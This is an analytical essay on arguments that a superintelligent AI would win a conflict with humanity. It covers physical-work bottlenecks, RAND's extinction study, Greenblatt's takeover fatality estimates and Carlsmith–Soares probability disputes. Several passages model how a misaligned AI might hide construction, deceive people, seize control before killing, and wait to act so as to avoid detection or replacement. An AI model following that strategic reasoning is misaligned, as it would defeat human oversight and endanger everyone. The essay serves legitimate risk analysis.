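The ten-year project is half thinking and half physical work. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster and the physical work takes as long as before, the project lasts about five years. If the AI can also make the physical work ten times shorter, the project lasts about six months, and at 100 times shorter it lasts about 20 days. The disagreement is therefore mostly about *w*, which depends on how good the AI's thinking is as well as how fast it runs.

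The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists several ways an AI might shorten the physical work. It might realise that earlier observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many quick but unreliable tests at once, combine several tests and untangle the results afterwards, or build better equipment. It could take its ten best guesses about how the world works and build a device that would work whichever of them was true.

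Accurate guesses could save much of the time that experiments take. Suppose a design depends on the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and each needs a month-long experiment that cannot start until the previous one has finished. Answering them all takes ten months. Somebody who guesses each answer with 60 per cent accuracy has only a 0.6 per cent chance of getting all ten right. With 90 per cent accuracy, the chance is 35 per cent. An AI that accurate could build eleven versions at once, one using all of its best guesses and ten that each change one answer. One of the eleven would be right 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for the weaker guesser. The AI could skip most of the ten months by doing some extra building work.

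But this only works if the AI knows which ten questions matter, and surprises often come from a question nobody thought to ask. The AI also still needs at least one round of tests to find out which of the eleven versions works.

Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with real examples, such as the Human Genome Project, which was supposed to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that people can greatly reduce a bottleneck once they work on it, but not that they can eliminate it, since the whole project still took 13 years. A superintelligence might have thought of the better methods at the start, but it would still have had to build the machines and get them working.

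Einstein's general theory of relativity is a stronger example, because thinking did replace a test. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until astronomers photographed the stars around the sun during an eclipse in 1919. They argue the delay didn't matter, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. The eight years must run from 1911, when Einstein first predicted how much the sun would bend starlight, since he did not complete the theory until 1915. His 1911 figure was half the correct one, and he corrected it by improving the theory, without any eclipse data.

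However, astronomers had spent decades measuring Mercury's orbit before Einstein could explain it, and he produced a theory, which he could write down on paper. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a faster civilisation could have tested the theory in less than a day with clocks on satellites, but they add that it would already need space flight. An AI planning a takeover would need working machines as well as correct theories, and it might have to build some of those machines before it could test the others.

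They also mention that the first GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, so the satellites would work whether or not the theory was right. Building both versions is a good way to avoid a test when there are two possibilities and the second clock is cheap. It is less useful when there are thousands of possibilities or each version needs its own factory.

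Their last example is space probes. A software company can release a faulty program and fix it later, but engineers can't easily repair a probe on its way to another planet, so they spend a long time getting it right and give it general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth. Engineers do build machines that work the first time in places nobody has visited, but they sometimes fail. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a contractor's software supplied data in imperial units and NASA's software expected metric ones. More intelligence would probably have caught that error, but it shows how bad information from a supplier can make a good design fail.

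In a discussion on Understanding AI, one participant said that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than a human team could, but that somebody would still have to build and test it. The participant argued that every simulation simplifies, and that the only way to find out whether the simplifications are safe is to compare the simulation with a real test. Others replied that engineers use what they have learned from earlier projects to get new skyscraper designs right the first time, without watching prototypes collapse. One added that a superintelligence could still run some tests, as long as it needed so few that it could finish before people reacted.

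Both sides are right about their own examples. Engineers can skip tests for skyscrapers because they know how steel and concrete behave, but it is harder to skip tests for something truly new. This is a problem for anyone who expects an AI to win with a technology that people have never seen. A stranger technology has a better chance of getting past people's defences, but there is less earlier data on whether it will work. Soares would answer that his favourite example, molecular machines, is not that strange, because biologists have studied the ones inside living cells for decades. But there is much less data on how a machine of a new design would behave inside a human body.

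### What a trial of novices shows about hands-on work

An AI without robots needs people to do its physical work, so it matters how far good advice can help a novice. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. In a physical laboratory, 153 novices worked either with help from AI models of mid-2025 or without it. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI help completed the full set of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those without it.

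If the two groups were about the same size, these percentages represent four and five people. That is too few successes to show that the models were useless. By a rough calculation, the AI could have nearly doubled the success rate or made novices much less likely to succeed, but a very large improvement is unlikely. At least for these models and this work, expert advice did not quickly turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

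The trial is weaker evidence about a superintelligence. The models it tested are more than a year old and were far from superhuman at explaining things. A much better adviser might see from a photograph what a beginner was doing wrong, or redesign the procedure to need less skill. A superintelligence could also avoid beginners, as in Soares's version of the argument, where the AI pays professional laboratories, whose staff already have the skills. A trial of novices doesn't test how well that would work.

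### Would people use the time?

The reviewer for Understanding AI draws a lesson from the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were more intelligent than the politicians they worked for, but none of them gained much political power. Their ideas were useless without the government's industrial effort to enrich uranium, so the government stayed in charge. By this reasoning, an AI that needed a big industrial project to win would depend on the people who controlled the industry.

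The same project also suggests that large physical work is hard to keep secret. Most of its more than 100,000 workers didn't know what they were helping to make, and it had an army to protect it, but Soviet spies still found out about it. An AI working against every government would have no such protection, and more people would be trying to discover its secret.

Slow physical work helps people only if somebody notices it. The table uses the ten-year project from before and assumes that people notice a secret plan after 60 days on average, as in the earlier detection example. In the last column, the AI is 100 times harder to detect.

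| Physical work | Length of the plan | Chance of staying hidden (60 days on average) | Chance of staying hidden (6,000 days on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As slow as before | 5 years | Almost none | 74% |
| 10 times shorter | 6 months | 5% | 97% |
| 100 times shorter | 20 days | 72% | Over 99% |

An AI that is good at either shortening physical work or hiding can therefore survive the wait. This makes the reply much weaker against a vastly superhuman AI, which would probably have some of each ability, than against one only somewhat better than people. The numbers favor the AI in one way, because they are based on the assumption that physical work is no easier to notice than computer activity. Building a factory requires land, electricity, deliveries and workers, all of which leave records that people could check.

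The AI might not have to hide the physical work, because people might do it willingly. One reader of the review asked whether a superintelligence could manage with existing energy supplies, or whether it would spend a decade trying to get planning permission to build more, as data centre developers do. Those developers are already trying to build more, and other companies are building robots and automated laboratories because they expect to profit from them. An AI that waited for them to finish would have no secret construction project for anyone to discover. Its own developers might replace it in the meantime, but each year it survived would leave it with less physical work to do.

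## The reply that extinction is hard to achieve by known means

An AI with money, factories and human helpers would still need a way to kill everyone. More than eight billion people live across almost every part of the world, and critics doubt that any known weapon could reach them all. Their reply applies to extinction rather than disempowerment.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon asked whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. Forecasters often give AI a 0 to 10 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the team doubted that such figures were much use to policymakers. Vermeer described the project for a general audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

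### What the RAND researchers found

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed to be wiped out. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis using three dangers that people often regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived to rebuild it.

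Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, which would make extinction very hard to achieve. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent, and the last few hundred thousand people would also be the hardest to reach.

The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all 12,000-plus warheads that nine countries hold. The explosions could not hit everyone directly, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

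The RAND researchers reached no firm conclusion about pathogens. They considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but expected some communities to isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill those people in some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes them as saying they "cannot rule out the possibility".

Speeding up ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and a large enough release could leave nowhere habitable. The researchers called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that AI's role in it was unclear.

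So the study is less reassuring than the reply people base on it. The word "conclusively" also makes its hypothesis easy to satisfy. An AI with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone by one of these means would not be a conclusive extinction threat, but the risk would be enormous.

The researchers also listed four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. The aim of causing extinction.
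2. Control of the key physical systems, such as those that launch nuclear weapons.
3. The ability to win people's help and to hide its actions for long enough.
4. The ability to carry on without people, since it would have to finish the job after society had collapsed.

They concluded that an AI without all four would fail. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

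### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objected that the study leaves out the usual way of seizing power, which is to show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless and then govern. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the country to surrender.

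An AI that had taken control in this way could later cause extinction by any method and at any speed. It would no longer need to hide or to have one weapon that worked on everybody. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to strike once and in secret, but much less of one for a government that knows where people live and decides what food and medicine reach them.

The figure from Rotterdam makes conquest look too easy. It leaves out the soldiers and civilians who died in the rest of the invasion. The Dutch also surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could clearly do more damage, and an AI would need some comparable way to threaten people. Germany lost control within five years because it had powerful enemies abroad, whereas disempowerment is permanent.

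But the occupation supports the Observatory's point about the order of events. The Germans began deporting Jews from the Netherlands to death camps in 1942, two years after the surrender. By then they could use the Dutch population registers, police and railways. They murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

One reader of the Observatory's reply defended RAND, arguing that the researchers had deliberately limited themselves to extinction and had not meant to comfort anyone about lesser disasters. That is fair, and RAND has studied loss of control separately. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers how governments and developers should prepare for an AI that has escaped human control. Still, the Observatory's argument limits what Vermeer's result can be used for. The difficulty of killing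 everyone would protect people from an AI that had to do it while they could still fight back, but it would give them little protection after they had lost.

The Observatory does not show that an AI could take control. The replies about gradual progress, human responses and slow physical work are as strong against a plan that starts with taking control as against one that starts with killing.

### Known weapons are a floor

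The Observatory also complained that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. A superintelligence might invent another method. New methods can't make the best known one worse, so a finding that the known methods would probably fail sets a lower limit on the AI's chances of causing extinction but no upper limit.

History partly supports this objection. A team of experts in 1937 would have said that a single aircraft could not destroy a city with one bomb. Physicists discovered nuclear fission the following year, and an American plane did it in 1945. But nuclear weapons also show that a revolutionary invention can fall far short of causing extinction. They were probably the largest jump in destructive power ever made, and eighty years later the RAND team concluded that launching all of them would leave survivors.

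Natural disasters are another reason not to treat the three scenarios as a complete list. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic work on the subject, notes that cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. The claim that an AI could cause such an event on purpose needs separate support.

Another reader asked why the Observatory had not named a method that would work. The answer that nobody could foresee a superintelligence's best plan also applies here, but it does not show that such a method exists.

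### Which obstacles would stop a superintelligence?

Some of RAND's findings depend on how good the attacker is, but its finding about nuclear war depends mostly on physical quantities. The number of warheads, the amount of ash and the area of farmland are the same whoever launches the weapons, so a superintelligence with only today's arsenal would also leave survivors.

But the nuclear arsenal could grow. Another RAND researcher, Edward Geist, said in a discussion covered by the news site The Debrief that today's weapons probably could not cause extinction but that countries could apparently build an arsenal that would. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly six times as many as it has now. An AI that controlled a major country's industry would not be limited to the present number.

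In the other two scenarios, the obstacles are mainly practical. Somebody would have to organise the work, avoid detection and reach the survivors, and greater ability helps with all of these. The climate scenario is the most worrying for anyone who uses the study to answer the decisive-capability argument, because the RAND team found that a large enough release of gases would make the planet uninhabitable, and a superintelligence should be good at solving the remaining problems. Even so, it would need to manufacture the gases on an industrial scale, and scientists could measure them in the air.

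Vermeer suggests reducing nuclear stockpiles, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would make it harder for any attacker, human or AI, to cause extinction by known means. He opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and he considers the catastrophe highly uncertain. The Observatory says it is irresponsible to wait and see what happens. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could find means beyond the known ones should expect Vermeer's measures to do much less against it than against a weaker AI.

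### What greater intelligence would supply

The four capabilities on RAND's list do not all come with greater intelligence.

Being superintelligent comes closest to guaranteeing the ability to win people's help and stay hidden, because a superintelligence would by definition be better at persuasion and deception than any human. Its success would still depend partly on what it had to hide. A factory, for example, would appear in satellite photographs, although the AI might persuade people that the factory made something harmless.

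Superhuman ability would not guarantee an AI control of all the key physical systems. Better hacking skills would get it into networked systems that have flaws, but not into equipment with no network connection. To reach that equipment, it would have to persuade or deceive the people in charge. How much it could control would therefore depend on choices people make beforehand, such as whether to let AI systems into the chain of command for nuclear weapons. A more capable AI would need people to make fewer careless choices, but it might still need some.

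Superhuman ability does not imply an aim of causing extinction. RAND's researchers treat that aim as a requirement because nobody could carry out their scenarios by accident. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares disputes that extinction requires it, arguing that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them anyway. It might, for example, cover the planet with industry and leave no habitable land. If he is right, RAND's list holds for the three methods the team studied, but an AI with very large building projects could cause extinction without meeting the first requirement.

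The ability to survive without people is the hardest one for an AI to gain through intelligence alone. AI systems run on chips in data centres, and people operate the power stations, replace broken parts and make new chips. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity. To survive, it would need robots that could do all this work and build more robots. It could design them quickly, but building a whole economy of them would be a huge physical project.

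An AI that wanted only control would not have this problem, because people could keep the power stations running for it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, says that today's systems cannot cause a loss of control, and that to do so they would have to get much better at long-term planning without supervision, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This list overlaps with RAND's second and third items, but it doesn't include a wish to kill people or a way to manage without them.

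### How likely is extinction after a takeover?

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, assumes that the AI wins and estimates how many people would die. He expects about half of the people alive at the time to be killed, and puts the chance that the takeover causes human extinction within 300 years at about 25 per cent. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The table gives his rough breakdown.

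| How everyone would die | Chance of extinction | Would the AI have to want people dead? |
|---|---|---|
| As a side effect of the AI's industrial growth | 15% | No |
| In the takeover, or in the AI's efforts to keep power | 5% | Only as a means |
| Because its goals involve killing people, or changing them beyond recognition | 4% | Yes |

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an AI that did not care at all about people, and had no outside reason to keep them alive, would end up killing them. But he thinks even a tiny amount of concern might save them, because keeping them alive would probably delay the AI's expansion into space by less than a month and use up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks an 85 per cent chance that the AI has some motive to spare people is reasonable. It might come to care about them in training, or it might expect other beings,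 such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing them.

A small motive might not be enough, because the AI could be impatient, be racing against rival AIs that would gain from any delay, or never get round to such a minor priority. Greenblatt puts the chance that such problems stop the motive from working at 20 per cent, which leaves about a 68 per cent chance that the motive exists and works (0.85 × 0.8). He then adjusts his estimate for the possibility that the AI cares about people much more than that.

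One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that the AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, the chance that this protection works falls from 68 per cent to 12. The reader argued that an AI would care about people for their own sake only if alignment had gone very well, and that in that case there would have been no takeover. Greenblatt's lower estimate of extinction therefore depends on AIs that are misaligned enough to seize power but still care slightly about people. No experiment has settled how common such AIs would be.

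More capability does not obviously push any of these figures towards 100 per cent. Greenblatt expects more deaths in the takeover itself if the AIs are less powerful, since they would find it harder to win without killing people. An overwhelmingly strong AI could be gentler, but it could also destroy the planet more easily, so whether greater capability makes extinction more likely depends on the AI's goals.

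If Soares's figure of 95 per cent for the downstream steps is read as the chance that a misaligned superintelligence takes control once it acts, multiplying it by Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction given control puts the chance of extinction at about 24 per cent. Soares would reject Greenblatt's figure because he expects an indifferent AI to kill everyone. But he would have to defend that expectation with claims about what AIs will want, and the chess comparison supports only the claim that they would win.

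Setting a deadline widens the gap between the probabilities of human disempowerment and extinction. If an AI took control in 2060 but needed people to run its power stations and chip factories until 2110, humans would be disempowered by 2100 but not extinct, even if the AI had been vastly superhuman from the start. Public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a disaster of this kind, often don't distinguish between the two outcomes. Axios notes that some people use the term for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Someone who finds the decisive-capability argument convincing has reason to raise their estimate of AI taking control much more than their estimate of extinction by 2100.

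## How much near-certain later steps change the overall probability

Anyone who becomes convinced that a superintelligence would almost certainly win has reason to raise their estimate of the probability of an AI takeover, by an amount that depends on how likely they previously thought the later steps were. Raising one factor in a product from *a* to 1 multiplies the product by 1/*a*. Someone who gave the later steps an 80 per cent chance should raise their total by a quarter, but someone who gave them 2 per cent should multiply it by 50.

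### How far apart Soares and Carlsmith are

Carlsmith also wrote a three-premise version of his six-premise argument. Its premises are that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems, that safe ones are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy, and that the unsafe ones disempower humanity. His estimate from this version was also about 5 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave the three premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, for an overall probability of 77 per cent. Most of the remaining 23 per cent is the chance that powerful AI takes longer than he expects. He told Carlsmith that he would be much more hopeful if it arrived after 2070.

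Soares then gave quick figures for the six premises as well.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 85% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith and Soares differ most on Disempowerment, which is mostly about the downstream steps. But if Carlsmith adopted Soares's 95 per cent for this premise and changed nothing else, his total would rise only from 5 to 12 per cent. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's 40 per cent, his total would fall from 69 to 29 per cent. Disempowerment therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.4 in the ratio between their totals, and the other five premises together account for a factor of about 5.7.

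The comparison is rough because Soares had in mind a more dangerous kind of AI than Carlsmith's definition requires. Part of the gap between their Disempowerment estimates may come from that difference, rather than from disagreement about how likely a given AI would be to disempower humanity.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objects to Carlsmith's method, arguing that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step about 50 per cent. The combined probability of *n* such steps is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 per cent for three steps and 1.6 per cent for six. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between these, so Soares suspected that the number of steps influenced the answer more than the evidence did.

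This is the multiple-stage fallacy. The online encyclopedia Arbital illustrates it in *Multiple stage fallacy* with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

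Trump's win doesn't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital argues that Silver would have been wrong about the last two stages even if Trump really had been a long shot at the start. Someone who has already won four stages is probably a stronger candidate than he first appeared.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, also point out that Silver's method gives inconsistent results. All 17 original candidates faced similar hurdles, so the method would give each of them about a 1 in 64 chance of winning. Those chances add up to only about 27 per cent, although one of the candidates was almost certain to win. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver later wrote that his early forecasts were overconfident and did not come from a statistical model.

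Suppose, as an invented example, that a candidate must pass six stages of a contest. There is a 10 per cent chance that he is strong and passes each stage 95 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance that he is weak and passes each stage 45 per cent of the time. Before the contest starts, his chance of passing any one stage is 50 per cent, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6 per cent. His true chance of passing all six is about 8 per cent, because a strong candidate usually passes them all. If he has already passed four, he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the last two is 68 per cent.

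Arbital describes two other ways an estimate can come out too low. Some of the steps may be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, even when these are right. The markets' 75 per cent implied something like an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention after that. Both would have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them.

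These are all mistakes in choosing the steps or the numbers. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so an estimate isn't wrong just because it has many steps. A critic has to show that a step is unnecessary or a probability is too low.

### Did Carlsmith make this mistake?

Carlsmith's figures average about 61 per cent per step. The same average across the three-step version would have given 23 per cent, but his estimate was about 5 per cent in both versions. This is some evidence that he was not just putting a comfortable number on each step, though not strong evidence, because he may have adjusted one version to agree with the other.

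He also argued, in reply to Soares, that some claims do require many separate things to happen. His example is the prediction that lightning will strike you next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction deserves a tiny probability however anyone divides it up. He thought the case for AI catastrophe contains at least two or three claims that reasonable people can doubt separately: that powerful AI will arrive, that aligning it is hard, and that people will fail and die as a result.

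If one factor affects several steps, Carlsmith recommends making it a premise. In Silver's forecast, that would have meant estimating how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggests a premise about a fast takeoff, or about general incompetence in how the world handles the problem. He doubts that everything is linked, since how hard alignment is has little to do with when powerful AI arrives.

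In the comments that Carlsmith was answering, Soares had listed some things that might have to go right for people to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who work on alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to look modest might give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares didn't endorse these numbers, but used them to show that a person can reach a low probability of either catastrophe or survival, depending on which one they break into steps.

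Carlsmith questioned whether people need all three. They might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If people had a 30 per cent chance of surviving without one or more of the three, and were certain to survive with all of them, the overall chance of survival would be 46 per cent. That is twice Soares's illustrative figure, which depends on every item on the list being necessary. Carlsmith's own list does better on this test, because it is hard to describe AI permanently taking power from humanity without powerful AI, a failure of alignment and great damage. He accepted that his list would miss a few scenarios, but didn't think they made up most of the risk.

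jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after Yudkowsky had criticised one of his posts. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. jefftk replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that businesses often use the same method to estimate how many people will go from seeing a product to buying it. Their estimates aren't perfect, but he says they are much better than guessing the total directly.

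In his defence of splitting an estimate into steps, jefftk shows that the method works when there is data on each step. A business can count how many customers reach each step, but nobody has such counts for misaligned superintelligences, so the probabilities are judgements. The judgements about later steps are the hardest to get right. jefftk admits that it is very hard to imagine three surprising things happening and then adjust fully to a world in which they did.

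### The dispute over a five-step estimate

The argument resumed when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 per cent, which he thought was insanely high for a risk of this kind. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wrote a reply. The table lists the five ways Bentham's Bulldog thinks people might avoid catastrophe. Each probability is conditional on the ways above it having failed.

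| How people avoid catastrophe | Chance that it works | Chance of catastrophe still left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds an AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes the AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Other alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch a dangerous AI, shut it down and ban such systems until they are safe | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

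Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had avoided it by assuming at each step that the earlier ones had failed. Harms thinks saying so is not enough. For example, one of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for expecting other alignment methods to work is that developers can shape an AI's drives by rewarding it during training, but that step assumes training with rewards has already failed to make the AI safe.

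Harms finds a similar problem in the last step. Bentham's Bulldog gives two reasons why an AI might be unable to win. The first is that it would need experiments that it couldn't run in secret. But the previous step assumes that people have failed to catch or stop the AI, so Harms asks why it would matter if the experiments were visible. The second reason, that there may be no affordable technology that could kill everyone, is still a good one after people have failed to respond.

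Harms also thinks 60 per cent is far too high for the step in which people catch and ban a dangerous AI. The AI would have to be frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep it banned. If each of these five steps has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five is 33 per cent. Harms criticises this method of multiplying steps, though the steps in his own list do look necessary.

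Harms also gives an example in which the fallacy exaggerates the risk. Suppose someone says that people must survive superintelligence every year to survive it for a century, and gives each year a modest-sounding 99 per cent chance of survival. They would conclude that there is a 63 per cent chance that everyone dies. Harms would use only two steps: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether things go well if they do.

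This dispute depends very little on whether a superintelligence would win. If Bentham's Bulldog accepted the decisive-capability argument and treated the last step to catastrophe as certain, his estimate would rise from 2.6 to 3.2 per cent. If he also assumed that people would not catch the AI and ban it, his estimate would be 8.1 per cent. His estimate is low mainly because his figures imply a 91 per cent chance that one of the two kinds of alignment works. If he lowered that chance to 50 per cent and kept his other original figures, his estimate would be 14 per cent.

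### Making the AI's strength a step of its own

The main factor linking the downstream steps is how capable the AI is when it acts. A vastly superhuman AI would probably be better at hiding, getting resources and finding a weapon. The best way to account for this link, following Carlsmith's advice, is to estimate the AI's capability first, and then its chance of winning at each level of capability.

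The next table uses invented numbers to compare a world in which a vast gap in ability is unlikely with one in which it is likely, on the assumption that a misaligned AI acts against people. Better defences cut a partly superhuman AI's chance of winning from 30 to 10 per cent but don't change the chances of the other two kinds of AI.

| AI's ability when it acts | Chance that it wins | How likely this ability is, if a vast gap is unlikely | How likely this ability is, if a vast gap is likely |
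|---|---|---|---|
| Near human level | 2% | 40% | 10% |
| Partly superhuman | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Vastly superhuman | 97% | 20% | 60% |
| Overall chance that the AI wins | | 32% | 67% |
| Overall chance with better defences | | 24% | 61% |

The 32 per cent comes from 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.97. Better defences cut the risk by a quarter when a vast gap is unlikely, but by only 9 per cent when one is likely. To achieve the same reduction of a quarter, alignment researchers would have to make misaligned AIs a quarter less likely.

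The decisive-capability argument therefore makes the later steps less important only in proportion to the probability of a vast gap. In the first world, there is an 80 per cent chance that the AI is not vastly superhuman, in which case it still matters a great deal whether governments respond and how long factories take to build. In the second, that chance is 40 per cent. Someone who fully accepts the argument but thinks a vast gap has a one-in-five chance should still care about defences.

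Even if those defences made it impossible for the two weaker kinds of AI to win, the risk would still be 19 per cent in the first world and 58 per cent in the second, because it would include every case in which the AI is vastly superhuman. Only preventing those cases, or showing that such an AI might lose, could reduce the risk further.

So the more likely a vast gap is, the more the total depends on whether the decisive-capability argument is right. Suppose a vastly superhuman AI has only a 70 per cent chance of winning, perhaps because there may be no technology that would let it win quickly. The total falls from 32 to 27 per cent in the first world and from 67 to 51 per cent in the second. In the second world, this lower chance of winning changes the total more than the better defences do.

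Someone could make a multiple-stage mistake with the same numbers. Suppose that the AI does a trillion dollars of damage 10 per cent of the time if it is near human level, 60 per cent of the time if it is partly superhuman, and always if it is vastly superhuman. In the first world, the chance of that much damage is 48 per cent. If winning always involves at least that much damage, the chance that the AI wins given that it has done the damage is 0.32 / 0.48, or 67 per cent. Somebody who forgot to update after the damage might multiply 48 per cent by 32 per cent and get 15 per cent, less than half the correct 32 per cent. The damage is evidence about the AI, and raises the chance that it is vastly superhuman from 20 to 42 per cent.

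### What would change the weights

The weights in the table depend on how fast AI improves, which measurements have not yet settled, and on when a misaligned AI chooses to act. If AI passes through the middle range as quickly as Soares expects, the chance that it is only partly superhuman is small. If that chance were 5 per cent, better defences would lower the total probability by one percentage point.

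A vast gap is more likely if the AI can hide and wait, and less likely if it has to hurry because its developers may replace it. In the example, though, it would take a very high risk of replacement to make a patient AI reveal itself early. Suppose the AI cares only about winning and would become vastly superhuman if it survived. A partly superhuman AI with a 30 per cent chance of winning now should wait unless it thinks the risk of replacement is above 69 per cent. An AI near human level should wait unless that risk is above about 98 per cent.

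Better defences make waiting more attractive to a partly superhuman AI. If they cut its chance of winning to 10 per cent, it should wait unless the risk of replacement is above 90 per cent. Its waiting can cancel out the benefit of the defences. In 100 possible futures with the weights from the first world, 40 contain a partly superhuman AI that is ready to act. If better defences lead 20 of those AIs to wait, developers might replace ten of them with safe models, while the other ten become vastly superhuman and then act. The AI would then win in about 32 of the 100 futures, the same as without the better defences.

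The benefit returns if developers are more likely to replace an AI that waits. If they replaced 15 of the 20 with safe models, the AI would win in about 27 futures. But a replacement helps only if the new model is safer than the old one. If developers trained it in the same way, it might have the same goals and more ability, and it would then be in a better position to wait.

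## Whether the remaining question belongs to machine learning experts

If the decisive-capability argument succeeds, a vastly superhuman misaligned AI would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe depends mainly on whether anyone builds one. That sounds like a question for machine learning researchers, who design and train AI systems. If they know the answer, everyone else should give their estimates a lot of weight.

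### The case for deferring to them

Two of the remaining unknowns are how capable AI systems will become and whether people can align them. Machine learning researchers know more about both than anyone else. They know which abilities have improved with larger training runs, how rewards change a model's behaviour, and which alignment methods have already failed.

This kind of knowledge can change an outsider's forecast. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, took part in a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity. Another participant thought it was a big mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning, and the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. Scott Alexander quotes McCluskey's account on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

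Sceptics also accept that a technical discovery would matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account of the 2023 project that brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, all under aliases. The researchers asked them to imagine that by 2030 somebody had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, and that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed it should work. All eight concerned participants and seven of the ten sceptics who answered said this would lower their estimate of the risk.

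A concerned participant with the alias Wesley said that nearly all of his worry was about two technical problems, how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors and how to prevent systems from merely pretending to share people's goals. He thought people would be fine if researchers solved both, and he put the chance of that outcome at about 50 per cent if they didn't, partly because the problems might turn out not to need solving.

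### Whether a vast mind would win is a different subject

The claim that a superintelligence would win is about physics, biology, war and economics. Chemists know more than machine learning researchers about whether there is a quick route to molecular machines. Intelligence analysts know more about how long people can hide a factory, and engineers know more about how quickly robots could replace power station workers. A machine learning researcher who gives a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe because a superintelligence would win is relying on all of these subjects.

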